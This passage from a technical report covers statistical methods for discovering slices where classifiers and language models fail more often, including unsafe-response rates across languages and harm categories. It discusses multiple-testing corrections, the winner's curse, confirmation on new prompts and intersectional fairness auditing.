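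The study used 60 groups of photographs: 20 slices from Domino, 20 from PlaneSpot, and 20 random samples of misclassified photographs as a baseline. Each group concerned one kind of object, such as trains or broccoli. A participant saw the top 20 photographs from each of 12 groups and wrote a hypothesis about where the classifier did badly, for example "broccoli on pizza". The researchers collected up to 40 photographs that matched it. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the classifier's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points lower than on that kind of object in general.

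Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had enough matching photographs to check. Among these, 35% were correct for the baseline of random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino, with standard errors of 7 to 8 points. Only Domino's advantage over the baseline was statistically significant. The same four researchers had developed PlaneSpot, so they had no obvious reason to favour Domino. However, they used CLIP to find the matching photographs, which may have helped Domino because it also builds its clusters from CLIP embeddings.

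In the baseline condition, people who looked at random errors formed a correct hypothesis about a third of the time, so a correct hypothesis is weak evidence that an algorithm helped. More than a quarter of the hypotheses based on Domino's slices were wrong by this standard, although participants found those slices easier to describe than the random errors.

Hypotheses based on slices that looked coherent were no more likely to be correct. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the hypotheses from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suspect this happens because the algorithms select errors, even from groups of photographs on which the classifier usually does well.

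Participants also described the same slice differently. Three people saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. A safety team could have several people describe each slice independently, then test each description on new prompts.

The study measured how often people's conclusions were right. It could not measure what share of the classifier's weaknesses they found, because nobody had a complete list.

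### Evidence from text

There is much less evidence for text, which is what safety evaluations deal with. Hua, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, introduced DEIM, a benchmark for text classifiers, and a method called Edisa. Edisa resembles Domino but also considers how far each prediction was from the correct answer, so it treats a narrow mistake differently from a confident one. They report that Edisa is easier to tune than Domino.

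DEIM tests a method in three ways. It first fits the method to labelled examples, applies it to unlabelled ones, and checks whether the classifier got the flagged examples wrong. It then compares the slices with 38 features of the text, including negation, sentence length, foreign words, toxicity, and the nationality or religion of the people mentioned. Finally, it checks whether the slices help improve the classifier, for instance by reversing its predictions on the flagged examples.

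In a task that involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the classifier wrongly accepted "It is Kim whom Sandy relies" and "It is on Kim on whom Sandy relies". A reader can easily see that both errors involve prepositions. Hua and colleagues conclude that Edisa is good at finding error-prone examples and the features they share.

DEIM has no planted slices, so it doesn't measure the share of real slices found. Its first test would also be misleading for safety. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 20% of Swahili prompts about privacy. A method that flags all of the Swahili privacy prompts and no others has found the slice, but 80% of the prompts it flagged would count as mistakes. The test suits classifiers that fail on most of a slice, and reversing a binary classifier's predictions only helps if it is wrong more than half the time.

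Wang and colleagues ran InfEmbed on a classifier that sorts news articles by subject and got 475 of 7,600 wrong. Nine of InfEmbed's slices contained 452 articles, of which the classifier got only 3% right. These slices therefore held about 438 of the 475 errors, or 92%. That figure is the share of errors collected, not the share of error slices found, and InfEmbed groups examples partly by their errors, which helps it collect them.

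One of the nine slices contained business stories that the classifier had classified as "world", possibly because they named a country. Another contained 139 articles with headlines such as "Intel Posts Higher Profit, Sales". Nearly all of these had the label science and technology in the dataset, but the classifier predicted business. Wang and colleagues suspect that the dataset's labels are wrong.

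### What carries over to safety evaluations

None of these tests measures recall on refusals or harmful responses. The closest evidence for language models comes from EvalTree, whose planted weaknesses concerned wrong answers to questions, and from the study of active slice discovery, which looked for groups of comments that people had already labelled.

The percentages from the image tests are a poor guide to how many safety failures a search would find, because the planted slices stand out far more than most safety problems do. In SpotCheck, the classifier fails on nearly every image in the slice and on about 1% of the others. The difference is much smaller for a language model that responds unsafely to 10% of one kind of prompt and 2% of the rest. It is also unclear whether slices planted with wrong training labels behave like those that arise naturally.

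The qualitative findings are more likely to hold, because they appeared in both artificial images and photographs. Narrow slices are harder to find than broad ones, and several slices are harder to find than one. A safety-trained model may well have several narrow weaknesses, such as a few harm categories in a few languages, and these would be hard to find for both reasons.

An evaluator can measure recall on their own data by planting slices in the results. They pick a cell at random, change some of its "safe" labels to "unsafe" until it reaches a chosen failure rate, run the search, and see whether it reports the cell. Repeating this for many cells and several failure rates gives the recall at each rate. To imitate an unrecorded property, the evaluator can hide one attribute, such as the framing, from the search.

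This works for methods that use only the prompts and the judge's labels. It would not be a fair test of GEORGE and other methods that use the model's activations, because changing a label doesn't change the activations. Testing those methods requires training a copy of the model to fail on the chosen prompts.

Recall depends strongly on the failure rate and on the judge. Suppose the evaluator searches the grid of 100 cells, with 50 prompts each, and flags every cell with at least five unsafe responses. The next table gives the chance of flagging a planted cell, first with a perfect judge and then with one that misses half of the unsafe responses in that cell.

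| True unsafe rate in the planted cell | Recall with a perfect judge | Recall if the judge misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 57% | 10% |
| 20% | 98% | 57% |
| 40% | over 99% | 98% |

If the other 99 cells have a true rate of 2% and the judge labels them correctly, about 27% of searches would also flag at least one of them by chance. A judge that misses half the unsafe responses reduces recall as much as halving the true failure rate would. SpotCheck cannot measure this loss because all of its test images have correct labels. In a safety evaluation, the judge is likely to be least reliable in its weakest languages, which may also be the tested model's weakest.

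## How can a real slice be told from a chance one, and what does strict checking cost?

A search can return error slices even when there are none to find. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 5% in all 100 cells of the grid of languages and harm categories, with 50 prompts in each cell. A single cell has a 1.2% chance of producing seven or more unsafe responses, a rate of at least 14%. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 100 cells is:

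1 − (1 − 0.0118)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 69%

About two in three evaluators who ran this test would therefore see a cell with nearly three times the average rate, although the model is equally safe in every cell.

### Why the worst cell looks worse than it is

On average, the highest of the 100 measured rates in this grid is 14%, nine points above the true rate. If the evaluator had chosen a cell beforehand, its 50 prompts would give an unbiased estimate. The bias arises because the evaluator picks the cell for its high measured rate, and so tends to pick one whose rate came out high by chance.

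Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes it in public rankings of language models, where part of the highest score tends to be due to chance. Keeping the test questions private doesn't remove this bias, because the bias comes from sampling noise.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the bias when a developer picks the best-measured of several candidates. For the worst cell of a grid, and with roughly normal errors, the formula becomes:

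average overstatement = (1 − real share) × spread × expected maximum

The real share is the fraction of the variance between measured rates that reflects true differences. The spread is the standard deviation of the measured rates. The expected maximum is the average highest value in a set of standard normal draws, one per cell, and is about 2.5 for 100 cells.

Suppose the cells' true rates do differ, with a standard deviation of two points around 5%. With 50 prompts per cell, sampling noise has a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so the measured rates have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, and real differences account for about 30% of their variance. The worst cell would then have a measured rate of about 14% and a true rate of about 8%. The evaluator would correctly conclude that this cell is worse than average but would overstate the difference more than threefold. With 200 prompts per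 cell, the worst cell's measured rate would be about 11% and its true rate about 9%.

### Star signs and a small Yoruba sample

The classic warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 patients with a suspected heart attack. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) reports that 804 of the 8,587 patients on aspirin died of vascular causes within a month, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 without it. The trial's statisticians then divided the patients by star sign and combined the least promising signs.

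| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| The other ten signs | 654 | 869 |

Aspirin seemed useless for people born under Libra or Gemini, but it seemed to halve the death rate for Capricorns. If aspirin works equally well for everyone and the signs are equally common, each sign still has about a 7% chance of showing no benefit, and it is more likely than not that at least one of the 12 will show none.

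The star signs produced a false exception to a real effect. A safety evaluator would make the same mistake by declaring a model safe in one language because few failures happened to occur there. Peto also warns that subgroup analyses are insensitive enough to miss important real differences. He suggests three partial remedies: predicting one subgroup difference and its direction before the trial, giving more weight to the overall result than to each subgroup's own, and looking at a more frequent outcome. Partial pooling, which is used in fairness auditing, is based on the second idea. To apply the third, a safety evaluator could count partly harmful responses as well as fully harmful ones.

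Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, shows how little a small cell can establish. He ran harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench on Llama 3.1 8B in English and five other languages, with 50 standard requests and 25 that came with added context. In Yoruba, six of the 25 responses to the contextual requests were unsafe, a rate of 24%. The 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, is:

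(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.24, n = 25 and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval runs from 11.5% to 43.4%. For English, which had no unsafe responses to 25 contextual requests, it runs from 0% to 13.3%, so finding no failures in a cell of this size doesn't rule out a failure rate of one in ten.

Yoruba's 24% is also the highest of the five rates for contextual requests outside English, tied with Swahili. The five languages together had 24 unsafe responses to 125 such requests, or 19%. If all five shared that rate, the worst of them would have about seven unsafe responses out of 25 on average. Yoruba's six are therefore no evidence that it is worse than the other four. An automatic classifier labelled those six responses, and no Yoruba speaker checked them. Gaikwad advises against relying on any single percentage and gives more weight to the combined comparison,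 in which 35 of 375 responses outside English were unsafe and none of the 75 in English were. If language made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.13%.

### Correcting for the number of slices

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the slice is no worse than the rest. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted error α by the number of slices tested, m:

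report a slice if p ≤ α / m

For 100 cells and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.0005. The next table applies different cutoffs to the grid with a true rate of 5%. The last two columns give the chance of flagging a cell whose true rate is 10% or 20%.

| Unsafe responses needed, out of 50 | p-value | At least one false flag in 100 cells | Recall at 10% | Recall at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.038 | 98% | 38% | 95% |
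| 7 | 0.012 | 69% | 23% | 90% |
| 8 | 0.003 | 27% | 12% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 1.6% | 2% | 56% |

An uncorrected test at the usual 5% level flags a cell with six unsafe responses, while a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to ten. The correction nearly eliminates false flags, but it misses almost half the cells with four times the normal rate of unsafe responses and nearly all those with twice the normal rate. In Gaikwad's data, comparing Yoruba with English on the contextual requests gives a one-sided p-value of 0.011. This is below 0.05 but above 0.005, the Bonferroni limit for his ten combinations of non-English language and request type.

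The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows some false reports as long as they remain a small share of the total. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r for which

p-value at rank r ≤ q × r / m

and then reports the first r slices. If the tests are independent, or related only in certain ways, the false discovery rate is at most q. With m = 100 and q = 0.1, a cell that stands out alone needs nine unsafe responses. If four cells have eight each, all four pass, and so would 12 cells with seven each. The procedure therefore loses less recall when a model has several real weaknesses.

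Overlapping slices can undermine this. A search through a lattice may report one real problem as nine slices, such as "Swahili and privacy" combined with different framings. If it also reports one false slice, that slice is only 10% of the ten reports but half of the two apparent problems that the evaluator investigates.

A permutation test takes the overlap into account. The evaluator shuffles the safe and unsafe labels across prompts many times, leaves the attributes unchanged, and records the largest lift in each shuffle. A slice's adjusted p-value is:

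(1 + shuffles whose largest lift is at least as large as the slice's) / (1 + all shuffles)

In the grid with no real slices, a cell with seven unsafe responses would get an adjusted p-value of about 0.69, and a cell with ten about 0.02. When slices differ in size, the largest lifts tend to come from the smallest slices, where chance has the most effect. The evaluator should then divide each lift by its standard error, because otherwise the test is unlikely to detect a large slice with a moderate lift. If the model answered each prompt several times, the shuffle must also keep all answers to the same prompt together, because they are not independent.

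Slice Finder, the tool that searches a lattice level by level, doesn't know in advance how many slices it will test. Chung and colleagues therefore use α-investing, which treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test spends some of the budget, and each significant result adds to it. Slice Finder risks the whole budget on every test, on the assumption that real slices come early because it tests simpler and larger slices first. The method limits this ratio:

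expected number of false slices / expected number of reported slices ≤ α

This limit is weaker than one on the false discovery rate. Suppose half of all searches return one false slice, and the other half return nine real ones. The average search then returns five slices, of which 0.5 are false, a ratio of 10%. But the false discovery rate is 50%, because half the searches return only a false slice. On census data, α-investing and Benjamini-Hochberg detected more of the real slices than Bonferroni. The paper is inconsistent about which method had the highest false discovery rate.

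A holdout set reduces the number of tests that need correction. If the search passes ten candidates to the holdout set, the evaluator divides α by ten, even if the search examined thousands of slices. The holdout estimate also avoids the bias from choosing the worst slice. But splitting the existing 5,000 prompts in half would leave only 25 per cell in each half.

### When a language model chooses the tests

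When a language model proposes the slices, the evaluator has no value of m to put into these formulas. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often such proposals are wrong. They ran five methods in which a language model questions another model and reports patterns in the other's behaviour, using its own judgement instead of a statistical test. None of the five tasks concerned safety. One was to find the dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and another was to find when an image generator favours cats of a certain colour.

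The researchers then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries. Their estimates of the false discovery rate ranged from about 40% to 95%, depending on the method.

To lower this rate, they spent half of the queries on proposing patterns and the other half on testing them. They converted each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the pattern isn't real:

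e-value = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

They then reported the k patterns with the largest e-values, choosing the largest k for which

k × (k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1 / α

where K is the maximum number of patterns the method may propose. Unlike the guarantee of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, this one holds however the tests depend on each other, but it demands far more evidence. With κ = 0.5, K = 10 and α = 0.1, a single pattern needs a p-value of 0.000025, compared with 0.01 under Benjamini-Hochberg. Madras and colleagues used a refined version that is somewhat less strict. It brought the false discovery rate down to around the target of 10%, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries.

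Madras and colleagues recovered some of this loss with their DISCO method. It stops testing a pattern once the evidence is clear or the pattern has used up its share of queries, and it replaces K with the number of patterns actually tested. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with a comparable guarantee. A simpler option may be enough for a safety evaluation. If the evaluator tests each proposed slice on its own new prompts, the p-values are independent and the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure applies.

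### JANUS

Repantis and colleagues designed JANUS for evaluators who start with a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long. It measures the lift of each property on a discovery set. To see how large a lift can arise by chance, it also creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes/no labels across the examples, which keeps the group sizes but breaks any link with the errors. For any threshold on the size of the lift, in either direction, JANUS calculates:

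estimated false discovery proportion = (L / K) × decoys above the threshold / properties above the threshold

L is the number of properties and K is the number of decoys. If six of ten properties and eight of 200 decoys exceed a threshold, the estimate is (10 / 200) × 8 / 6, or 6.7%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold whose estimate is at most 10%. It then measures the selected properties again on a holdout set and confirms a pattern only if the lift is in the same direction as before and is at least ten points.

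In a controlled audit, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions about linked tables, each asking for a renewal code, and got 102 right. The researchers had made some questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one to get from a project to its code. They tested ten properties, five of which were combinations of the others, and JANUS confirmed six:

| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Discovery lift | Holdout lift |
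|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | 67 | 48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | 55 | 42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusing rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | 44 | 34 |
| Long chain, confusing rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | 27 | 42 |
| Long chain, tables as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | 27 | 30 |
| Needed rows near the end | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The first five have the same cause, and the sixth is a group with fewer errors. The three largest lifts all shrank on the holdout set, as expected from the winner's curse.

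JANUS confirmed nothing in the benchmark samples from MuSiQue (150 questions) and LongBench v2 (115). In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had discovery lifts of at least ten points. Only one of them stood out from the decoys, and its lift fell from 36 points to five on the holdout set.

The standard Benjamini-Hochberg test at q = 0.1 did equally well, selecting the same six properties in the controlled audit and none on the benchmarks. An uncorrected test at the 5% level selected only four. The corrected test selected more because, with six of ten properties passing, its p-value limit rises to 0.1 × 6 / 10, or 0.06.

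Repantis and colleagues then measured false reports by shuffling the errors so that no pattern was real and repeating the audit 50,000 times. They measured missed patterns by simulating audits of the same size in which one real property raised the error rate from a baseline of 40%.

| Audit | False report, Benjamini-Hochberg | False report, JANUS | JANUS confirms a real 10-point difference | Difference that JANUS confirms 80% of the time |
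|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 1.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.6% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 1.4% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 46–47 points |

With the controlled audit's settings, JANUS was as likely to report a false pattern when none existed as to confirm a real difference of ten points. With the LongBench v2 settings, it was over five times as likely to report a false pattern as to confirm such a difference. Finding no patterns on the two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that no moderate ones exist.

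The high rate of false reports on LongBench v2 comes partly from using too few decoys. The audit had 41 properties and 100 decoys. If none of the properties has a real effect, there is a 41/141 chance, or 29%, that the largest lift belongs to a property rather than a decoy. When that happens, no decoy exceeds it, so JANUS estimates that none of its selections are false. In the simulation, 23% of audits passed at least one property to the holdout set. Raising the number of decoys to 1,000 cut the share of audits with a confirmed false pattern from 8.4% to 3.7%. Repantis and colleagues do not claim that JANUS limits the false discovery rate or that it is better than Benjamini-Hochberg. An evaluator with a fixed list of properties can use that standard procedure instead.

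All three audits tested one model on questions about documents, and none tested safety. The power figures also assume a 40% error rate and properties that half the examples share. Unsafe rates are usually much lower, so they vary less by chance, but a cell of one language and one harm category contains far fewer than half the prompts.

### Weighing missed slices against false ones

A missed slice leaves some users with a model that gives them harmful answers more often than the average suggests. A spurious slice costs the time to investigate it and sometimes leads to a needless fix. If the evaluator can put rough costs on both errors, a slice is worth pursuing when

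probability that it is real > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a 5% probability that a slice is real is enough to justify another look. This favours a loose threshold, but only for deciding which slices to re-examine, which takes little effort. A fix takes more work and can do harm. For example, training a model to refuse more Swahili requests because of a spurious slice makes it less useful to Swahili speakers. The evaluator should therefore screen loosely, and recommend a fix only after confirming the slice on new prompts.

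The number of new prompts depends on the rates to be distinguished and on the number of candidates. By the normal approximation, each candidate needs:

n = [z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the normal unsafe rate and p₁ is the rate in the slice. For ten candidates, a Bonferroni correction sets the permitted false-positive rate at 0.005 each, so z₁ is 2.58. For an 80% chance of confirming a real slice (80% power), z₂ is 0.84. The table gives the approximate number of prompts needed per candidate.

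| Rate in the slice and normal rate | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 5% | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| 10% and 5% | 150 | 265 | 375 |
| 5% and 2% | 190 | 330 | 460 |

The number of prompts needed per candidate rises steeply as the difference in failure rates shrinks, but testing ten times as many candidates raises it by less than 80%. The total still grows quickly with the number of candidates. Confirming ten candidates with a failure rate of 20% against 5% takes 360 prompts, while confirming all 100 cells would take 5,000, as many as the original test.

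The approximation overstates power for small samples, because the number of unsafe responses must be a whole number. With 36 prompts, an exact test requires at least seven unsafe responses, which a slice with a true rate of 20% produces only 60% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes 50 prompts, at which point the test requires at least eight unsafe responses.

Suppose five of the 100 cells have a true rate of 20% and the other 95 have 5%. The table compares three procedures that start from the same 5,000 prompts.

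| Procedure | New prompts | Real slices reported | False slices reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report cells with 6 or more unsafe responses | none | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Report cells with 10 or more (Bonferroni) | none | 2.8 | 0.02 |
| Flag cells with 6 or more, then confirm on 50 new prompts each | about 420 | 3.9 | 0.01 |

With about 8% more prompts, the two-stage procedure finds one more real slice than Bonferroni and reports almost no false ones. But it finds only about one in 20 slices with a true unsafe rate of 10%, because screening flags 38% of them and 50 new prompts confirm only 12% of those flagged. An evaluator who cares about a doubling of the unsafe rate needs a larger test at both stages.

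Confirming a rare slice with a random holdout set takes many prompts. Under the formula that Repantis and colleagues give for planning a holdout set, a slice with 1% of the prompts and a failure rate of 20%, against a baseline of 5%, needs about 4,500 holdout prompts. Only 45 of them would belong to the slice, so writing new prompts for that slice alone would take far fewer. The ten-point minimum lift in JANUS would also have to be lower for safety work. A slice with a failure rate of 5% against a baseline of 2% has a true lift of three points, so more data would make it more certain to fail the check.

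The evaluator should report the rate on the new prompts alone, because adding the screening results would bring back the bias. Even this rate is too high on average, since slices that fail the second test are left out of the report. With 50 new prompts, confirmed slices with a true rate of 20% have a measured rate of 22% on average, and those with a true rate of 10% have a measured rate of 18%. The overestimate is larger for the weaker slices because the test has little power to detect them, so only the few with unusually high measured rates pass.

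### When new prompts are a different slice

A failed confirmation can mean that the slice was spurious, or that the new prompts differ from the old ones in some way that matters. Suppose native speakers wrote the original Swahili prompts about privacy, which asked for help spying on a partner, and a language model wrote the new ones, which mostly ask about company data. Both sets fit the label "Swahili and privacy", but a low unsafe rate on the second set doesn't show that the first result was due to chance. Madras and colleagues similarly warn that a pattern may not hold beyond one way of generating prompts, so they instruct the proposing model to describe in detail how to test each pattern.

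New prompts can also be too similar to the old ones, as ProbeLLM's small variations would be. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) prevent a related form of leakage in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, which compares a model before and after a change, such as further training. A language model proposes differences from one part of the data, and the researchers test those differences on the other part. They keep all responses to the same prompt in the same part.

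In a blind test, a second language model is given a proposed difference and a held-out response, and scores which of the two models the response resembles. It is not told which model wrote the response. Pope and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at q = 0.05, then retest the differences that pass on prompts from other topics. After one model had learned from another model's written reasoning, an average of 108 of 135 proposed differences passed. The scores correctly ranked a response from one model above a response from the other 74% of the time within the original topic and 69% on other topics, compared with 50% for guessing. The weakest difference that passed reached only 59%, so a statistically significant difference can still be small.

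Similar steps can show how far a slice extends. Rerunning the original 50 prompts tests whether the failures recur. New prompts written by the same process test whether the failures extend to that kind of request, and prompts from a different author or generator test whether the description holds more widely. If the failures recur in the first two tests but disappear in the third, the slice is real but narrower than its description. The evaluator then needs a more precise description and another set of new prompts to test it.

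The definition of the slice must also stay fixed. If "long prompt" means longer than the median, a new set with longer prompts would move the boundary and change which prompts count. Repantis and colleagues therefore calculate each cutoff on the discovery set and apply the same number to the holdout set. Updating the model between the two tests causes a similar problem, because a lower failure rate could then be due to the update.

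## What does intersectional fairness auditing add?

Fairness auditors check whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others. They faced the problem of crossed attributes long before anyone searched safety evaluations for slices, first in employment lawsuits and later in tests of face-analysis software. They have developed ways to define an unfairly treated subgroup and to estimate rates in very small subgroups. They also disagree about which subgroups matter, a dispute that slice discovery researchers have mostly avoided.

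### From the courts to face analysis

*Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) examines how American courts handled discrimination claims by Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women sued over layoffs based on seniority. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all the Black women it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a recession. The court saw no sex discrimination, because the company had hired white women before 1964. It recommended joining the race claim to another lawsuit and refused to consider the combination of race and sex, which this report would call a cell.

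In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, the court did not let Moore represent all women or all Black employees, so she could use only statistics on Black women, who held between 0% and 2.2% of first-level supervisory jobs. Promoting two Black women would have brought their number up to the expected level, and the court would not infer discrimination from numbers that small.

Crenshaw argues that the experience of Black women is more than the sum of racism and sexism. In a table of failure rates, this would appear as an interaction between race and sex.

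In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) applied the idea to three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers split the scale in the middle into lighter and darker skin. All three systems did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

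The audit needed a new dataset because the existing ones had too few darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, they made up 4.4% of 500 people, or about 22. An error rate of 34.7% measured on 22 people has a margin of error of about 20 points. The new benchmark had about 271 darker-skinned women, which reduces the margin to about six points.

A year later, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the companies from the first audit and added Amazon and Kairos, which did significantly worse than the original companies. Amazon's system was wrong on 8.66% of all faces but 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and the figures for Kairos were 6.60% and 22.50%. With the same mix of people as in the first audit, darker-skinned women would account for about three-quarters of each system's errors, and the error rate for everyone else would be about 2.5%.

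### Fair by race, fair by gender, unfair by both

In these audits, the researchers chose the four groups themselves. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, asked what happens when nobody knows which combination to check. They imagined a population divided equally by race and gender, and a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women:

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both |
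|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier looks perfectly fair when checked by race alone or by gender alone, but each person's result depends entirely on the combination of the two. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intended it. It is harder to detect than the bad cell in the grid of 100 cells, which at least raised the rates for Swahili and for privacy. A search that splits the data on one attribute at a time, such as Slice Finder's decision tree, would find no useful first split.

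Such exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by chance, but a developer can push a model towards it by correcting one attribute at a time. In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), the same researchers trained classifiers on four real datasets and found that those trained to be fair only on single attributes were still substantially unfair to subgroups.

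Kearns and colleagues measure unfairness by multiplying two numbers:

weighted disparity = group's share of the population × |group's rate − overall rate|

A classifier is fair if the weighted disparity is at most γ for every group in a chosen collection. The disparity can be in acceptance rates or false positive rates. For false positive rates, the group's share counts only members whose correct answer is negative.

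For unsafe rates, the product is the group's surplus failures as a share of all prompts. In the grid of 5,000 prompts, the Swahili privacy cell has 1% of the prompts and an unsafe rate 37.6 points above the overall rate, so its weighted disparity is 0.38 points. All Swahili prompts together have a gap of only 3.4 points but make up 10% of the prompts, so their weighted disparity is 0.34 points. The two slices are therefore about equally serious by this measure, although the risk per request is seven times as high in the cell.

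Kearns and colleagues weight each group's disparity by the group's share of the data because rates in small groups are so uncertain. If the true unsafe rate in a cell of 50 prompts is 2%, the measured rate has a standard error of two points. Multiplying by the cell's 1% share reduces the standard error to 0.02 points. The auditor can then estimate the weighted disparity accurately even when the rate itself is very uncertain.

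### Auditing is as hard as learning

The same paper proves that finding an unfair group is computationally equivalent to a known problem in machine learning. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all people, and the auditor knows each person's protected attributes and result. If some group has a weighted disparity of γ, the auditor can guess each person's result from whether they belong to that group and be right at least 50% + γ of the time. In the example above, guessing that the classifier accepts Black men and rejects everyone else is right 75% of the time.

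Conversely, if a rule based on protected attributes predicts the results better than chance, then either the people it picks out or the people it leaves out form an unfair group. Finding such a rule whenever one exists is called weak agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can do this quickly on every dataset, even when the rules only combine attribute values with "and", as the cells in this grid do.

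The proof is about the worst case. Ordinary learning algorithms often succeed on real data, so they can be used for auditing. The difficulty also depends on the number of attributes. A program can check all 21,779 slices in the earlier example with five attributes, but 40 yes/no attributes would produce over a trillion combinations.

Kearns and colleagues regard computing time as the main obstacle and the amount of data as a smaller one. In safety evaluations, the amount of data is the larger obstacle because the auditor wants to know failure rates. These are harder to estimate for many small groups at once than the weighted disparities that Kearns and colleagues measure.

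To train a fair classifier, the researchers set up a game between a learner and an auditor:

1. The learner trains a classifier to make few errors, with an added penalty for unfairness to any group the auditor has flagged.
2. The auditor searches for the group with the largest weighted disparity, averaged over all the classifiers so far.
3. If that disparity is above γ, the auditor adds a penalty for the group, and the learner trains again.

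The final model picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision. In a test on 1,994 US communities, the learner used 122 features to predict which had high rates of violent crime. The auditor could define groups by 18 attributes, mostly about race, such as the share of each racial group among residents and in the police.

The error rate ranged from about 12%, with a weighted disparity of 0.025, to about 21%, where the auditor's regression method found no unfair group. Kearns and colleagues measured these figures on the training data. Even the fairest classifier was more accurate than always predicting low crime, which would have been wrong 30% of the time. Most runs settled only after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds.

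The auditor defined each group by a weighted sum of the 18 attributes and a cutoff. Such a group would be hard to describe in words, so a slice discovery method that returned it would fail the coherence requirement. But in this game the groups only have to guide the learner, so nobody needs to understand them.

### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) addresses the same problem for systems that predict probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so that, for example, about 10% of the cases it gives a 10% probability turn out positive. A multicalibrated predictor is calibrated within every group in a large collection of groups, which may overlap.

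Predictions that are calibrated only for a few broad groups can hurt people within those groups. If a bank gave everyone in a poor community the community's low average probability of repaying a loan, its predictions would be calibrated for the community but would hurt creditworthy members. Multicalibration requires calibration for every group in a chosen collection, so it rules this out if one of those groups picks out the creditworthy members.

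The learning algorithm repeatedly corrects predictions that are too high or too low for some group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that it can also correct an existing predictor without making it less accurate overall. This is an advantage over the learner and auditor game, in which improving fairness reduced accuracy. Finding the groups is again as hard as weak agnostic learning.

In a safety evaluation, the obvious use would be to check a judge model that outputs probabilities. Suppose a judge gives each of 1,000 responses a 10% chance of being unsafe, and human reviewers find that 100 are unsafe, so the judge looks calibrated. But if 100 of the responses are in Swahili and 40 of those are unsafe, the correct figure is 40% for Swahili and 6.7% for the rest. Correcting the judge would remove one source of spurious and missed slices, but only for groups where people have labelled enough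 responses.

Multicalibration also requires each group to make up at least a minimum share of the population. In the simplest analysis by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the number of labelled examples that suffices grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, divided by the sixth power of the minimum share. Going from 100 groups to 21,779 roughly doubles that number, while halving the minimum share multiplies it by 64. They improve on this bound, but it shows why researchers can cover very many groups more easily than very small ones.

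### What size weighting permits

In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object that weighting disparities by group size lowers the standard for the people whom fairness audits should protect. A group one-tenth the size of another can have ten times the disparity and still pass. If γ is 1%, a group with less than 1% of the population passes however large its disparity, because its rate cannot differ from the overall rate by more than 100 percentage points.

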